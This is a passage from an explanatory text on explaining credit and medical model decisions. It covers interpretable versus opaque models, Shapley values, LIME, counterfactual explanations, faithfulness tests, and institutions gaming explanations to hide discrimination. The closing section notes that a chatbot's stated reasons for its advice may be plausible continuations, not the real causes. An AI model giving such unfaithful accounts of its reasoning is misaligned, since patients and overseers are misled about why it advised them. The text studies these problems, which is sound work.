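A stand-in that is simpler than the model must disagree with it in some cases. If it always agreed, the model would be no more complex than the stand-in, since complexity here means the size of the smallest model that gives the same outputs. The disagreements may affect only strange applications that the bank never receives, or they may affect one applicant in ten. Rudin points out that a stand-in with 90% agreement gives a wrong account 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell which times. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a stand-in for an opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

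The two trade-offs are connected, because a stand-in that is faithful enough to rely on as an explanation may well be accurate enough to replace the model. When the output is yes or no, the error rates of f and g cannot differ by more than the share of cases in which they disagree. If the bank's model errs in 18% of cases and a stand-in agrees with it in 99%, the stand-in errs in at most 19%. The bank could then replace the model with the stand-in, and its error rate would rise by at most one percentage point. With 90% agreement, the stand-in could err in up to 28% of cases, so the guarantee is not much use.

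Two models that are each wrong in 18% of cases can disagree about as many as 36% of applicants, which may give some of those applicants a reason to challenge the result.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, the program that produced Eric Loomis's risk scores, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

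The short list is easier to fill in correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a 130-entry form has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. The short list's weak points are also easier to see. A defendant can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object.

A simple model that approximates a complex one can mislead even when it predicts the complex model's outputs well. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If Rudin is right, a defendant who challenged COMPAS for using race would be challenging something it does not do, though the score could still be unfair.

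Readable models can also improve accuracy in ways that a test on fixed data misses. Rudin's team used records going back to the nineteenth century to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms they compared differed by at most 1% in performance. But the engineers could read the simple models and notice problems in the data, and correcting these problems helped more than any change of algorithm.

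Her explanation for why simple models do so well goes roughly like this:

1. For many datasets, a large number of different models have nearly the lowest possible error. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing.
2. Every complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that behaves almost identically.
3. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complex model and everything close to it, it also contains that simple neighbour.
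4. So at least one model is both simple and nearly as accurate as the best.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives the assumptions under which one can prove this. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that one reason the set is often large is that many outcomes are partly random. If two applicants have identical files and only one repays, no model, however complex, can be right about both, so a complex model has less of an advantage.

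*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven different kinds of model were right about 70% to 74% of the time, and the most accurate was one people can read. A decision tree with only seven endpoints reached 72%. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain opaque models, because the organisers did not expect an interpretable model to do as well.

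The second step is the argument's weak point. Some patterns depend on so many features in combination that no short model approximates them well, and then the Rashomon set can be large without containing a readable model. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a bank will find a simple, accurate model for its own data. It is still a good reason to look for one before buying a complex model, and the bank can learn how much accuracy it would lose only by looking.

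### How large is the gap?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Andrew Bell and colleagues, 2022) compared models in two public policy settings and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It also found that people could understand opaque models about as well as interpretable ones, so the results did not fully support Rudin's argument either. Both kinds of model have improved since then.

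The main interpretable alternative is now the generalized additive model (GAM). It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Ana's formula is a special case in which every curve is a straight line. If the lines could bend, a third missed payment could take away more points than the first, and she could still read her points off a chart. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, such as income combined with age. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular model of this type.

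In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven generalised additive models (GAMs) with five opaque models on 20 datasets and found that the GAMs had competitive accuracy. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a review of published comparisons, also found that the loss of accuracy from using a GAM on tables of data was often modest.

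*TabArena* (2025), a larger public benchmark, is less favourable. On average, the best method's error was 8.3% lower than that of LightGBM, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, 14.4% lower than that of the EBM, and 30.6% lower than that of linear models like Ana's formula. These are relative reductions, so the differences in percentage points are much smaller. The results suggest that replacing straight lines with curves recovers most, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

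The newest competitors are foundation models for tabular data, which their developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A bank then gives the model its past loans as examples and gets predictions for new applicants without training anything itself. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. In medicine, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used ten models to identify people with a past heart attack among 442,067 survey respondents.

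The table gives each model's AUC. For loans, this is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Study | Data | Interpretable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | FICO loan data | Additive risk model, 0.806 | Support vector machine, 0.799 |
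| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Health survey | EBM, 0.843 | TabICL, a foundation model, 0.844 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 14 sets of loan data | Logistic regression, 0.715 | TabPFN-3, a foundation model, 0.764 |

In the first two studies, the choice of model hardly mattered. The choice of features mattered far more in the health survey, where every model's score fell by about 0.05 when the researchers removed two items that patients usually acquire only after a diagnosis. That drop was more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

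The third gap is large enough to matter to a lender. Out of 100 pairs, each with one defaulter and one repayer, TabPFN-3 would rank about five more correctly than logistic regression, a linear model. This is hard to reconcile with *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), which says that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they can't. But Baesens and colleagues did not test a GAM, so their result does not show how much a bank would lose by choosing a good interpretable model. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, though a lender could correct for that afterwards.

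*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did compare the two directly, on small datasets where the task was to predict a number. The foundation model TabPFN had the best average rank, at 1.63, followed by an EBM at 2.26, the opaque XGBoost at 3.30 and linear regression at 4.33. The researchers had used TabPFN to choose which combinations of two or three features to include in the EBM. A bank could likewise use the complex model for research and the simple one for decisions.

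Opaque models are still improving. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the latest version of TabPFN leads on TabArena's 51 datasets. On the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), it is 233 rating points ahead of TabPFN-3, which came out four months earlier. A lead of that size means it should beat TabPFN-3 in about four comparisons out of five. A bank that found a negligible gap between simple and opaque models in 2025 should measure it again.

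GAMs have an advantage when conditions change. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a GAM with pair terms that ranked seventh of 32 methods at sorting cases into categories and eleventh of 29 at predicting numbers. When the researchers left whole regions of the data out of training and tested the model on them, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. Such a model could help a bank that starts lending to people unlike its earlier customers.

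However, a model of that design with 23 features has 253 pair terms, each with its own chart. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says that the charts of widely used GAMs are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check, and proposes GAMs with simpler shapes, which were about as accurate as standard ones on six benchmarks. The most accurate "interpretable" models may therefore not help Ana much. When a bank compares simple and complex systems, it should use the accuracy of the model it can explain to her.

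### Images, text and open-ended tasks

Extremely complex neural networks are more accurate than simpler models on images and language. Rudin accepts this in a 2025 essay and attributes it to the lack of noise. If a photograph shows a chair, the right answer is always "chair", so a model can keep gaining accuracy by becoming more complex. A pixel, unlike a missed payment, also means nothing by itself, so a short list of important pixels would not explain much.

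Rudin's group has built image-recognition networks whose decisions users can partly follow. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a known species, and adds up the similarities. The first versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A user can see which parts the network matched, but not always why it scored them as similar.

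No short list of rules can replace a chatbot that answers a patient's questions about her symptoms. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's advice assumed a choice between a simple model and an opaque one, and that language models have removed that choice in many areas. He proposes dividing the work between a language model and a readable network of probabilities that experts have specified beforehand. In a benefits office, for example, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the claimant's documents, and the network would then reason from those facts.

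Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has found a reliable way to translate free text into such facts. Still, this design would let the claimant find many of the errors. She can't inspect a language model, but she can see that it recorded her income as 30,000 euros when her payslips show 13,000.

### The cost of an exact explanation

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, gives another reason to prefer simple models. Suppose a bank uses 50 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Ana could ask how few of these facts would have to change for her to get the loan. She could also ask for the smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the others are.

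Both answers are easy to find with a linear model. For the first, the bank sorts the facts by how many points changing each one would add, and works down the list until Ana passes. For the second, it picks the facts that hold her score down most, until no change to the remaining facts could make her pass.

The first question is also easy to answer with a decision tree. The bank checks each endpoint that results in approval and counts how many of Ana's answers would have to differ to reach it. The second question is hard to answer for large trees but trivial for a tree with seven endpoints.

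In a neural network, changing one fact can alter the effect of all the others, so sorting doesn't work. Checking every combination of 50 facts would take about a million billion runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second. Cleverer methods often find the answer much sooner, but nobody knows one that is fast for every network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) proves that the first question is NP-complete for neural networks, so a method that always answered it quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The second question is at least as hard.

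These results concern exact answers in the worst case. If Ana asks whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough, the bank can change that entry and rerun the model, however complex it is. It is harder for the bank to guarantee that no smaller change would have worked.

Simple models have this difficulty too, but at a different stage. Finding the best short model is a hard problem, as Rudin acknowledges, and takes skilled staff. CORELS took less than a minute to find its three rules and prove that no other list did better by its measure, although larger problems can take far longer. But a bank has to find its model only once, while it owes an explanation to every applicant who asks.

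### When the less accurate model makes fewer mistakes

Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans. An opaque model errs in 18% of cases and a simple one in 20%, so they make 18,000 and 20,000 errors. Some applicants then challenge the result and get it corrected. If challenges correct a errors under the opaque model and b under the simple one, the simple model ends with fewer errors when

20,000 − b < 18,000 − a, that is, when b − a > 2,000

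For example, if applicants get 900 of the opaque model's errors corrected (5%), applicants assessed by the simple model must get more than 2,900 of its errors corrected (14.5%).

This is harder than it looks, because people rarely challenge a loan they should not have received. If half of the simple model's errors are wrongful refusals, the 2,900 corrections must come from 10,000 people, so 29% of them would have to challenge their refusal and win. Reviewers would also uphold many of those refusals. Ana might be someone who would have repaid even though everything in her file is correct and suggests she would not, and a reviewer may have no way to know that. If only 4,000 of the wrongful refusals rest on a wrong or missing fact, nearly three quarters of those 4,000 people would have to notice, complain and win. Reviewers also make mistakes, and any good decisions they overturn must be subtracted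 from the total.

So challenges probably will not make up for a gap of two percentage points unless the bank makes them very easy. With a gap of 0.2 points, the simple model needs only 200 extra corrections, which seems achievable. Cordasco and Véliz's objection that explanations make decisions worse is therefore strong for some systems and weak for others, depending on the size of the gap, which each institution can estimate.

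A bank can only estimate how accurate its lending model is, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its error rate for refusals depends on assumptions about those people, which the bank should state when it cites accuracy as a reason for using an opaque model.

### Who bears the errors

The totals also treat all errors as equal. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, while a wrongful approval costs the bank money and may leave the borrower in debt. Suppose the errors divide like this:

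| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 10,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Simple model | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |

The opaque model is more accurate, and the bank will prefer it because it makes 4,000 fewer bad loans. But it wrongly refuses 2,000 more people. If the simple model wrongly refused more people instead, requiring it would harm applicants, and the value of an explanation would have to be weighed against the loans they lost. In medicine, inaccuracy and the lack of an explanation often affect the same patient. She may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one she can follow, so a hospital could explain the choice and ask which she prefers.

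Errors can also fall mainly on one group. In the heart attack study, the EBM detected 89.0% of the men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's, at the same threshold. An opaque model, XGBoost, had almost the same gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues nearly closed it in the EBM by editing the curves and pair terms that involved sex and adjusting the starting score for each group. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for both models. The EBM's advantage was that people could read it to see where the gap came from, including how sex acted through age, general health and smoking.

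The institution that chooses a model often does not bear the consequences of its mistakes, and a company that sells the model may bear even fewer. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. This seems easier to enforce, since a regulator would not have to decide whether two models are equally accurate. It would also force institutions to try building a simple model. The accuracy report should break down errors by type and by group, because a single accuracy figure would hide both of the problems above.

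### When not to automate

Sometimes neither model is good enough. Both models in the example are wrong about nearly one applicant in five. That may be tolerable for a small loan that other banks also offer, but not for a decision to stop someone's benefits. If the outcome is largely random, a more complex model will not help, and it may be better to stop predicting. An authority can pay benefits to everyone who meets published conditions without estimating who is likely to commit fraud.

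An institution should also hold off on using either model if only the opaque one is accurate enough and the people affected need reasons it cannot provide. Vredenburgh's prohibition on such systems applies here when the decision involves serious harm or something people are entitled to. The institution should do the same if nobody has the time or authority to hear challenges, since the simple model's main advantage in the example depends on challenges being heard.

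Human decision-makers can be slower and less consistent than the model, and just as biased, so the institution should compare their error rates with the model's on the same cases where possible. The institution can also automate only the favourable decisions, as in Buijsman's example of the health insurer. If the opaque model approved the 60,000 safest applicants, the bank would have to pay loan officers to read the other 40,000 files.

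## Producing an explanation of a score and checking that it is true

If Ana's bank uses a model that nobody can read, the bank needs a post-hoc method to explain why it refused her. The usual choices are a list of main reasons, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations. They also work on her three-feature formula, which is a good test case because anyone can check the results by hand.

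### Main reasons and Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the output. Ana's income added 1.5 points to her score, so on its own it helped her. It becomes a reason for the refusal only when the bank compares her with people who earn more, and every attribution of this kind needs a comparison.

Suppose the average applicant earns 38,000 euros, has 0.5 missed payments and has lived at the same address for six years. (These averages differ from those in the earlier American example.) Such a person would score 1.2, which is 1.7 points more than Ana. The gap divides like this:

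- income: 0.05 × (30 − 38) = −0.4
- missed payments: −0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = −0.9
- years at address: 0.1 × (2 − 6) = −0.4

The bank writes a list of main reasons by sorting these numbers and reporting the factors with the most negative ones. Ana's list would start with missed payments, followed by income and time at her address in either order. It would not show that missed payments counted for more than twice as much as either of the others.

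American credit refusal notices are lists of this kind. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to include a principal reason even when its connection with repayment is unclear, as it might be for the age of the applicant's car.

Simple subtraction works for Ana because the bank's formula adds up its features separately. In a more complex model, the effect of one feature can depend on another. Suppose the bank subtracts another 0.6 points from anyone who earns less than 35,000 euros and has missed two or more payments. Ana now scores −1.1, and it is unclear whether to attribute the extra penalty to her income or to her missed payments.

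Shapley values, which come from game theory, settle this by averaging. Start with the average applicant's record and replace its entries with Ana's, one at a time. If her income goes in first, it costs 0.4 points and the missed payments then cost 1.5, because they trigger the penalty. If the missed payments go in first, they cost 0.9 and her income costs 1.0. Averaged over all possible orders, income gets −0.7, missed payments −1.2 and the address −0.4. The general formula for feature j is

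Φ(j) = sum over all J of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of features and J is any set of features without j. The value v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J have Ana's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The second bracket is therefore the change in average output from adding j to J. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in J come before j. With three features, this share is 1/3 if J is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 if J contains one.

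Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(J) for every set of features. There are eight sets for three features but more than a billion for 30, so SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, often estimates the values from samples.

### A comparison Ana never sees

A different comparison group changed the second reason on Ana's list in the earlier American example, and it can also change the first. Suppose the bank compares her with the applicants it approved, who earn 50,000 euros on average and otherwise resemble the average applicant.

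| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Years at address | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total gap | −1.7 | −2.3 |

Income is now her main reason, although neither Ana nor the formula has changed and both columns are correct. Her main reason depends on a choice somebody at the bank made or on a software default, and a list of reasons doesn't show either. Using an interpretable model does not remove the problem, since Ana's formula is already as readable as a model can be.

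Refused applicants can also be compared with someone who has the best or nearly the best value on every feature. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes this as a common practice but does not prescribe a comparison. If Ana were compared with a customer who has an income of 100,000 euros, no missed payments and 20 years at one address, her attributions would be −3.5 for income, −1.2 for missed payments and −1.8 for years at her address, so missed payments would drop to last place.

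The main reason given for a score can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. *Do not explain without context* (2021) showed this with real credit data, and it still holds for newer methods. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the main reason for her score was her late payments. It changed to her use of credit when she was compared with people who had passed despite similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

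*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, says that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as the data resemble the model's training data. But its choice is between a training set and the full dataset that contains it, whereas Ana's two groups are different populations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that even within one population, repeated runs with different samples can produce different explanations for the same person and model.

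No single comparison is right for every purpose. Someone who asks why she failed when others passed probably wants to be compared with the people who passed. The bank can solve most of the problem by naming the comparison group in its explanation: "Compared with people whose applications we approved, your income was the biggest difference." It should also use the same group for everyone and keep the sample fixed.

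People can also easily mistake an attribution for evidence about repayment. Sudjianto and Burakov measure that evidence separately, by how much a feature changes the estimated risk once the rest of the record is known. If learning about someone's credit card debt raises her estimated risk of default from 10% to 20%, it multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. But if her late payments already reveal the same financial trouble, the card debt may add little to the estimate, even when it takes many points off her score. The attribution would then correctly explain her score without showing that the bank was right to count the debt so heavily.

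### LIME

LIME, which dates from 2016, approximates the model in the neighbourhood of a single case. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain Ana's refusal, the software would:

1. create many variations of her record, for example with a slightly higher income or one more missed payment
2. run the bank's model on each of them
3. give more weight to the variations that are most like her
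4. fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results

In mathematical terms, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

sum over variations z of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where f is the bank's model and w(z) is the weight of each variation. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Without the penalty, LIME would recover the weights in Ana's formula: 0.05 per thousand euros, −0.6 per missed payment and 0.1 per year. These weights are rates, whereas Shapley values are shares of the gap between her score and the average score. If Ana earned exactly the average income, her Shapley value for income would be zero while LIME would still report 0.05, and both numbers would be right.

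With an opaque model, the result depends on how wide a range of values the software tries around the applicant's own. Suppose extra income doesn't raise the score until total income reaches 35,000 euros, which adds a full point. If LIME tries only incomes from 28,000 to 32,000 euros, it will report that income has no effect. Ana might conclude that earning more would not help, when another 5,000 euros would have got her the loan.

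### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, state the standard problem as finding the change v that solves

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

where x is the applicant's record and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. Ana is 0.5 points short, so any change works if

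0.05 × extra income in thousands + 0.6 × fewer missed payments + 0.1 × extra years ≥ 0.5

Each of the three changes in the bank's letter (10,000 euros more, one fewer missed payment or five more years) satisfies this. So do combinations of smaller changes, such as 6,000 euros more and two more years.

How the software measures size determines which of the letter's three changes is the smallest. If a thousand euros, a payment and a year each count as one unit, the missed payment is the smallest change, at 1 unit against 5 for the address and 10 for the income. But the software might instead divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that item. If those differences are 20,000 euros, one payment and four years, the sizes become 0.5 for income, 1 for missed payments and 1.25 for the address, so the income change is the smallest. Ana never sees this choice either, but it matters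 less when the bank tells her all three changes, as its letter did.

Because the smallest change is hard to find in a complex model, most software finds a fairly small one that works. But the result holds only for the current model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that the advice may stop working if many applicants follow it and the bank then updates its model.

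### Testing an explanation for faithfulness and stability

A bank can test whether an explanation matches what the model did. One test is to add up the Shapley values, which must equal the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of the comparison group. This catches arithmetic errors but not much else, because incorrect values can have the same sum. For example, −0.1, −0.1 and −1.5 also add up to Ana's gap of −1.7.

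A better test is to change the record and run the model again. If the explanation gives missed payments as the main reason, replacing Ana's two with the average of 0.5 should raise her score by about 0.9, and replacing any other feature with its average should raise it by less. When features interact, the numbers will not match exactly, but a large mismatch needs investigating. If changing the supposed main reason hardly moves the score, the bank should not send the explanation.

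The bank can also try its explanation method on a model whose workings it knows. Sudjianto and Burakov tested their measure of evidence on simulated borrowers for whom they could calculate the true answer. The measure captured the effects of late payments and credit use fairly well, but weak effects were hard to distinguish from estimation error. A bank that sends four reasons to every applicant should therefore check whether its method can identify the fourth reliably.

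Stability is a separate requirement. If Ana had earned 30,100 euros instead of 30,000, her attribution for income would have changed by 0.005, and her list of reasons would have stayed the same. A 2018 study by Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola found that post-hoc explanations can change dramatically after a tiny change in the input, even when the prediction does not. Leonelli argues that this is unavoidable when a simple model approximates a complex one, and that an unstable explanation is worse than none. That seems too strong, because some models treat two similar applicants differently, and a faithful explanation of such a model has to change too. An unstable explanation gives the bank a reason to look for a fault, which may be in the model.

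Retraining is another source of instability. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked as the most important feature in 96 of them and second in the other four, but features in the middle of the list were ranked much less consistently. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compared rankings across years and found agreement of 0.758 to 0.912 on a scale where 1 means an identical order, which means that about 4% to 12% of feature pairs swapped places.

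Both studies ranked features by their average importance across all applicants, so they do not show how often the reasons given to one person would change. But they suggest that the first reason on a list is more reliable than the third or fourth.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Shapley values, LIME and the nearest counterfactual could each give Ana a different main reason, and she could confirm from the formula that all three were true. With an opaque model, one of the methods may also be wrong, and an applicant has no way to tell. The bank should find out what each method calculates and then rerun the model to check the results.

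### What attributions cannot show

An explanation can mislead even when the software calculates it correctly. Suppose an opaque model gives an income of 30,000 euros exactly as many points as the average applicant gets for income, and gives 31,000 euros one point more. Ana's Shapley value for income would be zero, yet a raise of 1,000 euros would have got her the loan.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers attribution methods that are complete (the shares add up to the gap) and linear (if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect). Shapley values have both properties. For moderately complex models, such as ordinary neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like "Would a higher income raise my score?"

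The reason is that a Shapley value combines the model's behaviour near Ana with its behaviour far away from her. One can change how the model treats incomes close to hers and keep the attribution the same by compensating elsewhere. Two models can give Ana identical explanations even though a raise would help her under one and hurt her under the other. Bilodeau and colleagues also found such failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Linear models like Ana's are an exception. For other models, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model many times to find out.

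Günther and colleagues extended this result to other kinds of explanation. They imagine a reader who considers every model the bank might be using. Ana's refusal rules out the models that would have approved her, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the reader can then exclude some way in which the model might have treated other cases, including Ana with a different income. Whether this is possible depends on how complex the model might be:

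| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the model at one point (LIME is a relative) | Any smooth function | A function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Some change that works | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
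| The smallest change that works | (none of the types they studied) | Any of the types they studied |

The smallest change that would reverse a refusal is so informative because it also implies that every smaller change would have left the refusal in place. But practical software is rarely guaranteed to find the smallest change. With the other methods, collecting more explanations does not help, since any finite number can be as uninformative as one.

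Even some generalised additive models fail the test. Shapley values recover how much each of the model's curves contributed to Ana's score, but if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, she can't be certain from those values how a slightly different income would have changed her score.

These theorems are about what a reader can know for certain, and a typical bank's model is probably less erratic than the proofs allow. Its depth is also limited, so Shapley values are informative about it in principle, but that guarantee can be of almost no practical use. A model that adds up 500 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree of depth 3,000 at most, and at that depth the guarantee requires a sample of about 2^3000 applicants.

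Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is. For example, the bank could tell Ana, "We would still have refused you with any income from 25,000 to 39,000 euros, if everything else had stayed the same." The bank can check this by running the model on every whole euro in that range, which takes only 14,001 runs. Ana would learn more from this statement about what a raise could do than she would from a Shapley value.

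### Deception and explanation hacking

LIME and SHAP both test a model on made-up records, some of which could not belong to a real person. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of credit use, which is a customer's balance divided by her credit limit. If the software changes only the balance, the limit or the credit use, the record contradicts itself. A dishonest company could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against made-up ones, so that its explanations look harmless.

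Researchers deceived LIME and SHAP in this way in 2020, and later work showed that skewed or manipulated comparison data can also distort SHAP. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and concluded that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model is fair. A harmless-looking explanation from the bank is therefore weak evidence that it does not discriminate, so an auditor should choose the comparison data herself and test the model the bank really uses, preferably on real applications.

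A bank can also mislead people without tampering with anything. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how a company can search through many true counterfactuals for the one that suits it. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and publishes the one that gives the desired result.

They discuss a 65-year-old loan applicant. If his age counted against him, a bank could still truthfully tell him that a higher income would have got him the loan. He would get practical advice but never learn about the factor he might have wanted to dispute. Similarly, if Ana's bank knew that points for time at an address disadvantaged recent immigrants, it could mention only missed payments to every immigrant who had any.

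Faithfulness tests cannot detect this, because every statement is true. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh trace the problem to the demand for explanations that people can act on, and argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead. A bank can at least choose its selection rule before it sees any applications and apply the rule to everyone. It can also list every feature that alone would have changed the result, including those the applicant cannot change. The American commentary's ban on omitting a principal reason also helps, but lenders still have some choice over the comparison that determines which reasons are principal.

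### Are explanations equally good for everyone?

Explanations can be accurate on average but poor for a minority. Suppose a bank explains its opaque model using a simpler model that gives the same result for 90% of applicants. If one applicant in ten belongs to a minority, the simpler model could match the opaque one for 92% of the majority but only 72% of the minority. More than a quarter of minority applicants would then receive an explanation of a result the opaque model did not give.

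Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 study that found explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities. They list several possible causes, including a lack of data about a group and a stand-in too simple to capture how the model treats its members. The 2020 finding does not show how large the gap is in today's credit models, so a bank has to measure it. The bank can use the same methods as before, but it should report agreement, stability and the results of rerunning the model separately for each group.

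A different problem arises when the explanations are accurate but the reasons differ between groups. In an example from the survey, two loan applicants are identical except for their group. The bank approves both, but its model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference, but comparing explanations might, provided that they are faithful for both groups. Even equally faithful explanations are less useful to a group that finds them harder to understand.

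### What legal experts made of the explanations

Passing these tests does not show that an explanation satisfies the law. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge common explanation methods against the GDPR. They contacted about 30 people, received nine valid questionnaires, and then held six interviews of about half an hour each.

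The experts played legal consultants at an imaginary bank that used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model correctly classified 81.5% of applicants in a German credit dataset. Each expert considered two refused customers, one whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one whom it had rated wrongly.

For both customers, every expert saw global SHAP, a chart of how much each feature matters across all applicants. Each expert also saw two of three local explanations. Local SHAP showed how each feature had affected the customer's own result. DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave two examples of changes that would have led to approval. LORE gave one rule that explained the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

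| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could she use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Opinions varied |

The experts mostly found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One suspected that the global SHAP chart was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve a customer's chances. Another thought DiCE's advice was good for keeping customers happy but no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. The experts' answers differed little whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer.

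Several experts wanted plain-language text alongside the charts, and two argued in the interviews for adding a justification. In the questionnaires, the experts preferred local explanations to global ones, though two interviewees suggested combining them. State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. They think compliance depends on whether an explanation allows people to exercise their rights.

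The results show how some specialists reason, but there were too few participants to generalize to lawyers as a whole. The researchers also assumed that the explanations accurately described the model, so a real customer could be worse off than the table suggests. They designed the study while the AI Act was still a draft, before the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that ruling, the court suggested that companies could tell people how different data would have changed the result, which fits the experts' slight preference for DiCE as a basis for contesting a decision. But the ruling also requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, and two examples of customers who would have been approved do not explain that procedure.

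## Checking what a language model says about its own advice

Explaining Ana's score takes special software, or at least someone who can rerun the bank's model. But people who get medical, legal or financial advice from a chatbot can ask it why, and it replies fluently. A growing number of people take medical questions to chatbots, according to *Dr. Bias* (2025), and *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) cites several studies in which patients found the answers empathetic and trustworthy. However, the reasons a chatbot gives may have little to do with what produced its advice.

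A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. At each step, the model takes in the whole conversation so far, calculates how likely each possible next piece is, and adds one. Suppose a chatbot advises a patient to see a doctor within the week, and she asks why. The model repeats the same process and might produce "because of your family history of heart disease". It generates this answer as a plausible continuation of the conversation, without looking up a record of how it arrived at the advice. The answer may therefore be a good reason to see a doctor without being the real reason for the model's advice.

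The stated reason can still be accurate. If family history strongly affects the model's advice, the same learned associations may also lead it to name family history when someone asks why, but only a test can show whether they do.

### Where the reasons come from

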